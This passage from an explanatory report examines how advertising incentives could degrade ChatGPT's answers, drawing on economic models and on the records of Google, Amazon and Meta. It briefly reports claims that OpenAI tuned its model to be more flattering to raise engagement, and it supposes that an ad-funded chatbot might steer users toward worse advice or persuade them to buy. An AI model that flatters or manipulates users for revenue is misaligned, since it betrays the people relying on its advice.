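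But advertisers can reach the same person on the search engine or on the website. The more ads the person sees on the website, the less an ad on the search engine is worth. The search engine therefore sends some people to the website with fewer ads, even when the other site would suit them better. A chatbot with ads could have the same reason to send the runner to a worse shoe guide if the best one is full of shoe ads. The incentive disappears if the two sites are alike, or if advertisers don't treat ads on the search engine and ads on the websites as substitutes.

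In the model, sharing ad revenue can also improve search results. A search engine that receives a share of one website's ad revenue has a direct reason to send people there, but it also earns more from every user and loses more when poor results drive users away. If it already favored that website, the payments reduce the bias when sending 1% more people to the site would drive away more than 1% of the search engine's users. If it earned about the same from both websites, it would have little reason to favor either and more reason to give good results. Similarly, a chatbot company that earned the same amount whichever shoe the runner bought would have no financial reason to recommend one over another, although it would still want the runner to buy something.

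All of this depends on users reacting to bias. De Cornière and Taylor assume that people know how biased the search engine is before they decide to use it, which they concede may seem strange. The assumption is probably less realistic for a chatbot, because the runner sees one answer and not the better one it replaced.

Burguet, Caminal and Ellman (2017) found that a monopoly search engine may also distort its ad auction by giving too little weight to relevance, so that merchants with high profit margins win more often. OpenAI could do the same in its own auction, but it would risk losing users who got tired of irrelevant ads.

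### Enshittification as a theory

In *Tiktok's enshittification*, a 2023 essay on his blog Pluralistic, Doctorow argues that a platform begins by treating its users well, often at a loss. When they can no longer leave easily, it makes the service worse for them to attract business customers. When those customers depend on it too, it takes as much as it can from both groups and gives the money to its shareholders. If ChatGPT followed this pattern, advertisers would eventually suffer along with users.

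In *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*, Doctorow (2024) also explained how platforms do this and why so many seemed to do it at once. Platforms can change prices and rankings from moment to moment and for each user, which he calls "twiddling". This prevents users and business customers from understanding the deal they are getting. An auction that sets a new price for every conversation, using predictions only the platform can see, fits the description well.

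He thinks managers are no greedier than before and have always gone as far as they could. But he argues that the four groups that used to stop them have all become weaker: competitors, regulators, users who could protect themselves with tools such as ad blockers, and employees who refused to make a product worse.

The constraints make the theory easier to test than the stages alone, because they imply that a platform should stay good for longer if it has strong rivals and employees who resist making it worse. Chatbot companies currently have strong rivals, and AI researchers can probably change jobs more easily than the laid-off technology workers Doctorow had in mind. But users can't easily block ads inside a company's own phone app, and no ad blocker can remove bias from an answer.

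Doctorow also thinks a platform can go too far, because even users who feel trapped eventually leave. The strategy therefore works only in moderation. But Pluralistic describes product managers, executives and activist shareholders who all prefer quick returns, which makes it hard to stop in time. The company in the month-16 example has the same problem.

### Two warnings from early 2026

Zoë Hitzig quit OpenAI on the day it began testing ads, after two years of working on how its models were built and priced, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a *New York Times* essay, which DT Next also ran as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

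Hitzig doesn't consider ads immoral, and she expected the first ones in ChatGPT to follow OpenAI's rules. She worried about later ones, because OpenAI was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules." She cited Facebook as a precedent, saying it had promised users control over their data and votes on its policies, then gradually abandoned both promises under pressure from advertising. She thought ChatGPT could do more harm because people had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly in the belief that it had no ulterior agenda.

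Hitzig also suspected that the decline had already begun. OpenAI's principles forbid it to maximize engagement solely for ad revenue, but she cited reports that it was already optimizing for daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. If so, that is evidence that OpenAI will put growth ahead of its users' interests. But it happened before ChatGPT had any ads, so it also shows that a company can face that temptation without advertisers. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic that opposes ads in chatbots, similarly concedes that a service funded by its users satisfies them "just enough to keep them paying."

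Hitzig worked on pricing at OpenAI, so her account of how the company thinks about money deserves some weight. However, her essay contains no internal evidence about the ads, and her main claim is a forecast. She also rejected the idea that OpenAI must choose between running ads and offering a product only the rich can afford. Her alternatives were a surcharge on business customers to pay for free users, independent oversight with binding power over how the company uses personal data, and a trust or cooperative to control that data.

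A few weeks earlier, in Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders had written that they expected AI companies to follow Google, whose search engine they think now serves the company better than its users. They added that a chatbot can respond to each person's doubts, so it can persuade people in ways that a page of links can't. They cited a review of 121 randomized trials in which AI models changed people's attitudes and behavior about as well as humans did. A chatbot as persuasive as a decent salesperson could have a large effect if a billion people use it. The trials don't show that companies will use chatbots to persuade people to buy things.

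Schneier and Sanders also give a reason companies might hold back. AI models quickly become interchangeable, so a company that wants people to pay needs a way to stand out, such as being trustworthy. OpenAI sells subscriptions as well as ads, and a scandal about biased answers on the free plan could drive away paying customers too.

### How conversion data could make ads better

Conversion data can also fix a problem that advertising already has. Rewarding clicks, like paying factory workers by the piece, encourages quantity regardless of quality. In an invented example, two ads compete to appear below the chatbot's answer to the runner. One reads "This common shoe mistake is ruining your knees" and the other reads "Cushioned shoes for a first half marathon, $120".

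| | Alarming ad | Plain ad |
|---|---|---|
| People who click | 2% | 1% |
| Clickers who buy | 0.5% | 6% |
| Value per thousand impressions at $4 a click | $80 | $40 |
| Value per thousand impressions at $60 a sale | $6 | $36 |

Selecting ads by clicks alone favors the alarming ad, while selecting them by sales favors the plain one, which also wastes less of people's time because fewer of them click on something they don't want. This is a good argument for OpenAI's claim that better measurement improves the ads users see. It is strongest when advertisers would otherwise pay for clicks or impressions without knowing what users do next.

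A sale still measures what the seller wants. If the runner buys the shoes and hates them, the system counts the sale as a success unless the retailer reports a return and the system accounts for it. An ad for an expensive loan may also get many sign-ups from people who will regret them.

de Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, provide a way to separate good cases from bad ones. They ask whether the seller's interests and the buyer's are congruent or in conflict. If they are congruent, the seller that benefits from biased advice has a reason to offer a better deal than its rival, and buyers may even do better than they would with unbiased advice. If they conflict, the favored seller offers a worse deal and buyers lose. A running shop that depends on repeat customers may be closer to the first case, and a lender that profits from late fees is closer to the second.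 Conversion tracking would help both of them find customers.

A company can improve its ads while making its chatbot's answers worse. It could use sales data to replace an alarming ad with a plain one and, in the same month, release a version of its model that recommends more things to buy.

### When ads pay for a better model

Ads can improve the answers themselves if the company spends the money on a better free model. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, studied when it would choose to do so. In their model, a monopolist offers plans that differ in the capability of the AI, the intensity of the ads and the price. Users differ only in how much they value quality, and each picks the plan that suits them best. Their main equations are:

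*user's benefit = value placed on quality × capability × (1 − δ × ad intensity) − price*

*ad revenue = λ × capability × ad intensity + r × (ad intensity − ad intensity² ÷ 2)*

Ad intensity runs from 0 to 1. At full intensity, ads destroy a share δ of the AI's capability, for example by making users trust the answers less or hold back useful details. The number λ measures how much more the ads earn when the AI is better, and *r* measures what they earn regardless of quality.

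The results depend on how each plan affects the others. If the company improves the free plan, some subscribers will switch to it unless the company cuts their price. A company that earns money only from subscriptions therefore gives nothing useful to people who would pay little. Improving the free plan can be worthwhile if doing so also increases ad revenue. The following table applies the paper's formulas to one of its examples, with δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and *r* = 0.15.

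| Out of 100 users, starting with those who value quality least | Compared with subscriptions alone |
|---|---|
| 25 | Nothing useful in either case |
| 42 | Better off, with full ads |
| 18 | Worse off, with some ads |
| 15 | Worse off, paying more for the same ad-free plan |

The people on the ad-free plan pay more because the plans below it have become less attractive, so they have nowhere better to go.

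A user can be better off with a worse product if the price falls enough. The user in 60th place gets 40% more capability than before, but ads destroy so much of it that the service is 44% worse than the old ad-free one. The user still prefers the new plan because it costs less than half as much. Someone who judged the plan only by its underlying model would wrongly conclude that ads had improved it.

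In this model, conversion tracking raises *r* if it makes every ad more valuable regardless of how good the answers are. The company then shows more ads on some plans, lowers the quality of those plans, and charges more for the ad-free plan. If sales data make ads more valuable mainly when the AI understands the user well, tracking raises λ. The company then has more reason to give free users a good model, but also more reason to show full ads to more people. ChatGPT's ad system uses both the conversation and past sales to predict purchases, so tracking probably raises both *r* and λ.

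Ji and colleagues also found that limiting ads can help users without a complete ban. In another example, the total benefit to users was 0.049 with ad intensity capped at 78% of the maximum, compared with 0.042 under a ban and 0.032 with no limit. However, where some users get nothing useful even with ads, lowering the cap slightly below the maximum leaves users worse off overall, because it reduces the revenue that pays for the free plan. In the model, cheaper computing improves service without showing any user more ads, and the company's profit rises or stays the same.

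The paper assumes that better answers make ads more valuable. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't establish it. It also leaves out much of what worries the critics. In its model, the company announces its plans and sticks to them, so it can't break a promise, and it loses users as soon as it annoys them. The paper leaves revenue from completed purchases to future research. It is good evidence that ads can pay for a better free product, but weak evidence about how a real company will behave after several years of quarterly targets.

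### How easily users can leave, and how long the owner can wait

In the month-16 example, the outcome depends on how many users leave. The table keeps the gain at 8% and changes only the extra monthly loss of users.

| Extra users lost each month | Month in which revenue falls below its old level |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4 |
| 0.5% | 16 |
| 0.1% | 77 |

The company soon discovers its mistake if people can switch easily. Otherwise, it may not see the damage for more than six years, by which time most of the managers who approved the change will have moved on.

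Whether the change is a mistake depends on how much the owner values future revenue. If the loss continues indefinitely at 0.5% a month, an owner who counts all future revenue should reject the change unless they value a dollar a year from now at less than 46 cents today, and hardly any owner discounts the future that heavily. If the loss is 0.1% a month, the threshold is 86 cents, and the owner of a risky technology company might reasonably accept the change.

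A product can therefore get worse in two ways. A company may harm itself because its tests are too short, in which case longer tests and better incentives would protect both users and shareholders. Or it may fully understand the harm to users and go ahead because they have nowhere else to go. Measuring that harm better would not prevent this, and might even show the company how much harm users will tolerate.

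*Ads, Incentives, and Destiny* argues that Google's ads got worse while the *New York Times* kept its ads separate from its journalism, partly because readers can easily change newspapers and Google would gain far more by making ads harder to distinguish from other content. The essay overstates the contrast, because the *Times* has sold labeled "paid posts" that resemble articles since 2014. Still, the point about switching seems right, and switching chatbots may become harder. Today, anyone can ask Gemini about running shoes instead of ChatGPT. But once ChatGPT has three years of information about someone's injuries, budget and training, a new chatbot will give that person worse advice at first, even if it has no ads.

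The owner's willingness to wait for long-term revenue may also change. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. If it made a change this month with the effects in the month-16 example, revenue would be higher than before in every month of 2027. Investors who looked closely at how long users stay might notice the harm, but only if OpenAI gave them the figures.

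## What happened at Google, Amazon and Meta as their ad revenue grew?

Google, Amazon and Meta have sold ads for long enough to show whether companies act on these incentives. Government lawsuits and internal documents obtained by reporters have revealed a good deal about what happened inside them. These sources vary in reliability. A judge's finding is more reliable than an allegation in a lawsuit because the judge has heard both sides. A leaked document can be genuine but incomplete, and a company has a strong interest in defending itself when it responds.

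### What Google's founders expected

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, then graduate students at Stanford, introduced Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. Their search engine carried no ads, and in an appendix they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers." For example, Google's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought a company that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also pointed out that the better a search engine is at finding what people want, the fewer ads people need.

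Google began selling ads two years later. In *For What It's Worth*, Battelle (2007) returned to the appendix because he saw the number of ads in Google's results gradually increasing.

The warning is somewhat credible because Brin and Page had no ad business to defend or attack when they wrote it. But the crudest version of their prediction hasn't come true, as far as anyone has shown, because Google doesn't sell places in its unpaid results. The closest official finding is from 2017, when the European Commission found that Google had put its own shopping service, where merchants pay for their listings, at the top of the page while pushing rival comparison sites far down the unpaid results. Google contested the decision, and the EU's highest court upheld it in 2024.

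### How the ads came to look like results

Google also changed how it marks its ads.

| Year | Change on Google's results page |
|---|---|
| 2013 | A small yellow "Ad" label replaces the shaded background behind the ads |
| 2016 | The label turns green, like the web addresses beside it, and some searches show four ads at the top instead of three |
| 2019–2020 | The label turns black and sits where ordinary results show a website's icon |
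| 2022 | On phones, the word "Sponsored" appears in bold on its own line |
| 2025 | One "Sponsored results" heading covers the whole group of ads, and users can hide them |

In June 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to search companies, saying that the features separating ads from other results had become less noticeable in recent years. For most of the next seven years Google made those features even less noticeable. It said it wanted a simpler page with clear labels. After the 2020 design reached desktop computers, so many people complained that Google said within two weeks it would try other versions.

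The last two rows show changes that helped users. A bold "Sponsored" is easier to see than a small black "Ad", and a company that only ever took more from its users wouldn't add a button for hiding ads. Google had far more revenue in 2025 than in 2013, so growth in ad revenue doesn't by itself explain all the changes.

### The missed target of 2019

In February 2019, Google's search ads were on course to miss their revenue target for the quarter. Ads executives declared a "code yellow", Google's term for a problem serious enough to take engineers away from other work. The emails that followed became government exhibits in the search monopoly case.

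Ben Gomes, who ran search, wrote that his team was "getting too close to the money." The emergency ended in late March. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran ads, credited "heroic RPM engineering" and complained that the number of searches was still growing too slowly. RPM is revenue per thousand searches, so Google had made up the shortfall by earning more from each search.

Gomes then drafted a reply explaining why the number of searches was a bad target. He wrote that his team could easily raise it by doing things that hurt users, such as turning off spelling correction. Someone who mistyped "marathon shoes" would then have to search twice, which would increase the count. He was "deeply deeply uncomfortable" with this. The case is a clear example of the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which a measurable task crowds out one that is harder to measure.

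The technology writer Ed Zitron made these emails famous in *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024). He argued that the ads side had won, citing Raghavan's takeover of search in 2020. He also suspected that a change to Google's rankings in March 2019 had let low-quality sites back in. Google called that "baseless speculation" and said the change was meant to improve results. It also said its ad systems do not affect unpaid results.

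Zitron had little evidence about the ranking change beyond its timing. The emails show that people responsible for ad revenue pressed the search team for growth and that the head of search objected. They contain no decision to turn off spelling correction or make the rankings worse.

### What the court found

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and in search text ads, mainly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine.

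First, the judge found that Google had charged "supracompetitive prices", meaning higher than it could have charged with real competition, according to excerpts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. Google did this partly by adjusting its ad auction. In one technique, called squashing, it raised the runner-up's predicted click rate so that the winner had to pay more.

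In the earlier example, a shoe retailer bid $40 per thousand impressions and paid $30 to beat a sports drinks company with a relevance of 0.6. If the auctioneer raises the drinks company's relevance to 0.66, the retailer still wins but pays $33. The user sees the same ad, and the retailer can't tell why the price went up. Mehta found that Google kept such increases small enough for advertisers to mistake them for normal changes in auction prices.

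Google had found a way to raise ad prices without improving measurement or showing more ads. This did not directly annoy users, though shops may pass some of their ad costs on to customers.

Mehta also found that Google's text ads had become a worse product for advertisers. Advertisers received less information about which searches had triggered their ads, and they could no longer opt out of a feature that matched their ads to similar searches. ChatGPT advertisers have started out with even less information, because they get no report on individual prompts.

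In the other finding, Mehta cited a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue even if it significantly reduced the quality of its results. He treated this as a sign of monopoly power, because a company with real competitors would expect to lose customers.

This is the best evidence in the three cases that users may not leave when quality declines. In the month-16 example, the extra monthly loss of users would be close to zero. But Google measured how far it could lower quality without harming its business, and the judge did not find that it then did so. In the same opinion, the judge called Google the industry's highest-quality search engine and credited its engineers with constant innovation.

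In the remedies opinion of September 2, 2025, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep paying for default placement. Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the verdict but stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google responds that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

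Another judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google had also illegally monopolized some of the tools that websites use to sell ads. In September 2026 she declined to break up that business. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objected that two judges had now ruled against Google but left it able to do the same again. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

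### Irrelevant ads at Amazon

Amazon is a shop, so it seems to have a strong reason to limit irrelevant ads. If one pushes the right product down the page, Amazon may lose a sale.

The FTC and 17 states alleged in September 2023 that Amazon had cluttered its search results with irrelevant ads. According to their complaint, Amazon's staff called these ads "defects", and Jeff Bezos, the founder, told executives to accept more of them because they were so profitable. One example was an ad for deer urine, which hunters use, in a search for water bottles. The complaint also quotes concern within Amazon that barely relevant ads were crowding out good unpaid results.

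If the FTC's allegations are accurate, Amazon is a clearer example than Google of a company knowingly trading quality for ad revenue. But the FTC chose the quotations, and Amazon has not yet had the chance to put them in context at trial. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, called the suit "wrong on the facts and the law" and said the practices it attacks had brought shoppers lower prices, more choice and faster delivery.

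The trial is due to start in Seattle on March 29, 2027, before a judge without a jury, according to Rhodes (2026) in *Price Fixing*. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether a delay in a related California case should push that date back. Knox (2026), in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, writes that sellers find Amazon's fees and policies even worse now than when the FTC sued. This matches the stage in Doctorow's theory when a platform turns on its business customers.

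On August 31, 2026, the FTC and 22 states filed a separate suit alleging that Amazon had secretly overcharged advertisers more than $20 billion by manipulating how it set ad prices, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. In its reply, Amazon (2026) says that the average cost per click of its search ads stayed flat after inflation from 2019 through 2024, while the conversion rate rose 24% between 2021 and 2025. It credits more relevant ads.

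If the figures are right, a higher conversion rate is evidence against the claim that the shop was filling up with junk. But the rate counts only people who clicked, so it misses shoppers who had a worse experience because they had to scroll past deer urine to reach the water bottles. The complaint's examples also come from before September 2023, so relevance may have fallen first and recovered later.

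Amazon's defense that its prices didn't rise implies that its ad growth came from volume. Its total ad revenue rose from $19.8 billion in 2020 to $56.2 billion in 2024, which is 2.8 times as much. If the price of a click only kept pace with inflation, about 21% over those years, the number of clicks must have grown to about 2.3 times its 2020 level. This estimate is rough because the totals include video and other ads that Amazon prices differently. More shoppers, more searches, better ads and more ads per page could all have contributed, and Amazon's statement doesn't separate them.

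Amazon also argues that advertisers set their bids by how well their ads perform, not by how Amazon describes the auction. So an advertiser that tracks its sales should be safe from hidden price increases, because it will notice the higher cost per sale and bid less.

Conversion tracking protects advertisers from losing money on ads, but it doesn't stop the platform from taking nearly all of the gain. The shoe retailer in the squashing example has good sales data and knows that a thousand impressions are worth $40 to it. It will refuse to pay $41, but it will keep buying at $33 or $39.

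### Scam ads at Meta

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents written between 2021 and 2025. In late 2024 Meta had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In one document, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud.

*Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, repeats the 10% figure and adds that Meta's systems blocked ads only when they estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Under that rule, Meta would ban none of ten advertisers who were each rated 90% likely to be frauds, although nine of them would probably be cheating people. Reuters found that Meta instead charged such advertisers more as a penalty, which makes it harder for them to win auctions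 but earns Meta more when they do.

According to the documents, there was also a limit on enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta's revenue for those six months was about $90 billion. If a tenth of that came from ads for scams and banned goods, the team could remove only about 1.5% of the revenue from those ads before reaching the limit.

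Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate ads. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Other documents Reuters saw partly support him, since they include targets for cutting the share of revenue that comes from scams.

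Meta did not publish a better estimate. Even if the true share were 3%, it would have come to almost $5 billion in 2024. Meta's reply about the 0.15% is harder to judge, because a number in a forecast can work as a limit if managers have to explain why they exceeded it, and outsiders can't know whether Meta's managers had to.

Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, called for a federal investigation of Meta's profits from scams (U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley Call for Federal Investigation of Meta's Profiting from Scams*, 2025). The reporters, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham, won a Pulitzer Prize for their coverage of Meta. In September 2026, three users who had lost money to fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes sued the company (MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026). On October 22, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads (Washenko,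 *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*, 2026). The state alleges that Meta both profited from such ads and helped create them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Of the three companies, Meta is the clearest example of ad optimization hurting users. Reuters found that people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because Meta's system shows people more of what they respond to. *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) describes a proposed class action alleging that Meta's tools helped swindlers optimize and target their ads. This is plausible, because a swindler can install a tracking pixel as easily as a legitimate business can, and can report each victim who fills in a form as a conversion. A system built to find more people like those who converted will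 then show the ad to people who resemble the victims.

### Did Google's results get worse?

Emails about revenue don't measure quality. For Amazon and Meta, most of the figures come from the companies or their opponents. Researchers can collect Google's search results because they are public, but surprisingly few have done so over time.

The most careful attempt is by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*. They ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" in August 2022, then repeated them about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They collected the top 20 unpaid results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. For comparison, they used ChatNoir, a simple research search engine with a fixed collection of web pages.

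They were looking for pages that exist mainly to earn commissions from affiliate links. These links send the reader to a shop, which pays the page's owner if the reader buys something. Honest reviewers use them, but so do sites that publish many lists of products they haven't tested.

| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
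| Spam sites among the most frequent websites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Only about 2% of the web pages in the whole collection had affiliate links, so every search engine returned far more of these pages than a random selection would. Pages ranked higher in the results had more affiliate links and more repetitive text.

Affiliate spam in Google's results decreased somewhat over the year. Several spam sites disappeared after Google updated its rankings, but similar pages gradually returned until the next update. Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its worst pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though it had started with far more of them. But on all the search engines, the pages' vocabulary became steadily less varied, which Bevendorff and colleagues take as a sign that the writing was getting worse. Google replied that product reviews are a small part of search and that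 it had done better than its competitors.

Google's results did not clearly get worse during that one year, and any decline was smaller than at the other search engines. The researchers did not count ads, and they started more than three years after the code yellow, so the study couldn't have detected a sharp decline in 2019.

Other measurements are also inconclusive. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) compared results from October 2023 and March 2024, a period in which Google completed five major updates. Only about 36% of the pages returned for a typical search in October still appeared in March, but the average quality of the websites hardly changed.

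*The enshittification of online search?* (2025) is less favorable to Google. In October 2023, its researchers searched Google and Bing for 1,467 questions about the programming language Python. Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, appeared at an average position of 1.9 on Bing and 2.8 on Google. Many of the sites that Google ranked highly were little known to programmers and, in the researchers' experience, often full of ads. The comparison is sensible if Stack Overflow really gives the best advice, which the researchers assume. But because it covers a single month, it can't show whether Google had become worse, only that it did worse than Bing on these questions.

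### Spam, tracking or market power?

Many people who think Google has declined blame spammers. A search executive interviewed in *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024) blamed AI-written spam and "SEO parasites", referring to search engine optimization, the practice of designing pages to rank well. Bevendorff's results fit this explanation better than the one about ad revenue. Bing and DuckDuckGo also depend on ads, but they had more spam than Google despite having small market shares and a strong incentive to win users from it. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) also examined product reviews on YouTube and judged at least a third of the videos they retrieved to be spam or low quality.

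ChatNoir had the least spam and no ads, but this is weak evidence that ads lead to more spam, because spammers have little reason to design pages for a research tool with hardly any users.

However, the spam and advertising explanations overlap, because an affiliate commission is a payment per conversion. Amazon, whose affiliate program was by far the largest in the study, can afford to pay for reviews of anvils and alphabet toys because it can trace each sale to the page that sent the buyer. Conversion tracking may therefore have made Google's results worse without Google doing anything, by giving thousands of people a reason to publish product lists. A chatbot that searches the web for shoe reviews may use the same lists, whether or not it sells ads.

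To find out what drove the companies' own decisions, it helps to put the three candidates side by side.

| | Conversion tracking | Ad load | Market power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Available to advertisers since the early 2000s | Up to four ads at the top since 2016, instead of three | Court found a monopoly in 2024; on appeal |
| Amazon | Nearly complete, because Amazon runs the checkout | FTC alleges Amazon raised it knowingly | FTC alleges a monopoly; trial due in 2027 |
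| Meta | Weakened by Apple in 2021 | Grew by roughly 11% per user in the year to mid-2026 | Court ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had not proved a monopoly |

Conversion tracking doesn't explain well when these companies' problems appeared. Google's advertisers could already track sales when almost everybody thought its search was excellent. Meta's documents about scams come from the years after Apple had cut off much of its data. Amazon has better sales data than any company that relies on pixels, and the FTC accuses it of showing ads that hardly anyone would want. OpenAI reasonably hopes that better signals will lead to more relevant ads, but if the allegation is true, good signals did not stop Amazon from adding bad ads when the extra revenue was attractive.

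This doesn't show that conversion tracking was harmless. All three companies had it in some form throughout, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without it. Without it, they would probably have had smaller ad businesses and less revenue to protect.

Market power is a better-supported explanation, though mostly for Google. Sridhar Ramaswamy ran Google's ad business until 2018 and left, according to *The enshittification of online search?*, over concerns that Google cared more about showing ads than about its users. He then founded Neeva, an ad-free search engine funded by subscriptions. Neeva shut down its consumer service in 2023, and its founders said that getting people to pay had been easier than getting them to try a new search engine. If people won't try even a good ad-free alternative, Google risks little by showing one more ad. The ruling in Meta's favor complicates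 this explanation, since Meta apparently tolerated a great many scam ads without being a proven monopoly.

The clearest similarity between the three records is that managers were reluctant to miss a revenue figure: the quarterly target at Google, allegedly the profit on extra ads at Amazon, and the 0.15% at Meta. This supports the part of the argument that says companies measure revenue faster than harm to users. It gives much less support to the claim that better conversion data starts the process.

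### The companies nobody sued

Google, Amazon and Meta are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 companies sell ads and 10 of them let their products decline badly. If lawsuits and leaks expose five of those 10 and none of the others, every publicly known case will be one of decline, even though 90% of the companies behaved reasonably. The real numbers are unknown, but the known cases certainly make decline look more common than it is, because governments sue the largest companies and employees leak the most shocking documents.

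The evidence from within each company is also selective. The government's lawyers searched millions of pages for the most damaging. An email in which a manager turned down a profitable ad because users would hate it is of little use to a plaintiff and would rarely reach a newspaper. Gomes's objections became public only because they also showed what he was objecting to.

Companies can also treat customers badly when no advertiser is involved. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of tricking people into subscribing to Prime, its paid membership program, and of deliberately making it hard to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

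A fairer test would follow many online services from their first years, some with ads and some without, and measure the quality of each in the same way. Nobody has done this. Bevendorff and colleagues came closest, but they studied three commercial search engines for one year, and all three sold ads.

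## How do users respond when a service shows more ads?

Randomized experiments on users can isolate the effect of ads, whereas the records of Google, Amazon and Meta mix it with everything else that changed at those companies. Platforms run many such experiments but publish few, and may prefer to publish the ones that make them look good.

### Almost two years on Pandora

Pandora, an American internet radio service, plays free music with ads between songs. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month test on almost 35 million Pandora listeners, from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, got three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 10% of listeners kept the usual four breaks with an average of 1.5 ads each.

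Pandora couldn't sell every ad slot, and the test covered only its phone apps, so the groups differed less than planned. Listeners heard 2.7 ads an hour in the lightest group, 3.6 under the usual schedule and 5.0 in the heaviest group. In the last month of the test, the lightest group listened 1.8% more than people on the usual schedule, and the heaviest group listened 2.9% less. The relationship was almost linear, with each extra ad per hour reducing listening by 2.1%. Most of the loss came from people who opened Pandora on fewer days or stopped using it. The ads had little effect on how long people listened once they had started.

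At the start of Pandora's test, 10% more ads reduced listening by about 0.2%, but by the end the reduction was 0.7%. A test of a month or two would therefore have shown only a third of the loss. The loss grew for a year and, unlike the one in the invented month-16 example, mostly leveled off after 12 to 15 months.

More ads also led some people to pay $4.99 a month for the ad-free version. Each extra ad per hour raised the share of subscribers by 0.14 percentage points and lowered the share of people still listening by 0.34 points, so more than two people left for each one who subscribed. Listeners over 55 were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while younger people were more likely to leave.

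*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora test that changed the number of ads shown to more than 7 million users over 18 months. The effect on subscriptions leveled off in less than six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year. A company that ended the test after six months would therefore measure the full gain in subscribers but underestimate the loss in listening.

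The researchers' agreement with Pandora kept them from saying whether the extra ads made the company more money, but a rough calculation suggests they did. The group that got the most ads heard 38% more ads per hour than people on the usual schedule and listened 2.9% less, so it heard about 34% more ads in total. Pandora therefore earned more from these listeners, even after the full drop in listening, unless the price of an ad fell by about a quarter.

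Goli and colleagues also checked whether Pandora could have learned the same thing without an experiment, by comparing listeners who happened to hear more or fewer ads. Even with adjustments for age, zip code and past listening, this comparison made the effect on listening look three times as large as it was. It also made ads seem to reduce subscriptions, when they increased them. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same ad, so the people who listen most run out of ads to hear. A chatbot could have the opposite problem, because people who often ask it about shopping will see many ads and also use it a lot, which could make ads seem to increase usage.

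### Learning to ignore ads

People who stay may stop looking at the ads. Researchers at Google call this ads blindness, meaning that users become less inclined to click on ads because of the ads they have seen before. It is hard to measure because adding ads changes the number of clicks immediately, and that change hides the slower one. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google's search ads group separated the two:

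1. Google randomly split browsers into two groups and showed one of them a different set of ads, usually for about three months.
2. It then showed both groups the same ads. Any difference in clicks at this point had to come from what people had seen earlier.
3. To get results sooner, Google also showed the new ads each day to a fresh random set of browsers that normally saw the old ones. On that day they saw the same ads as the long-term group, but without months of experience of them.

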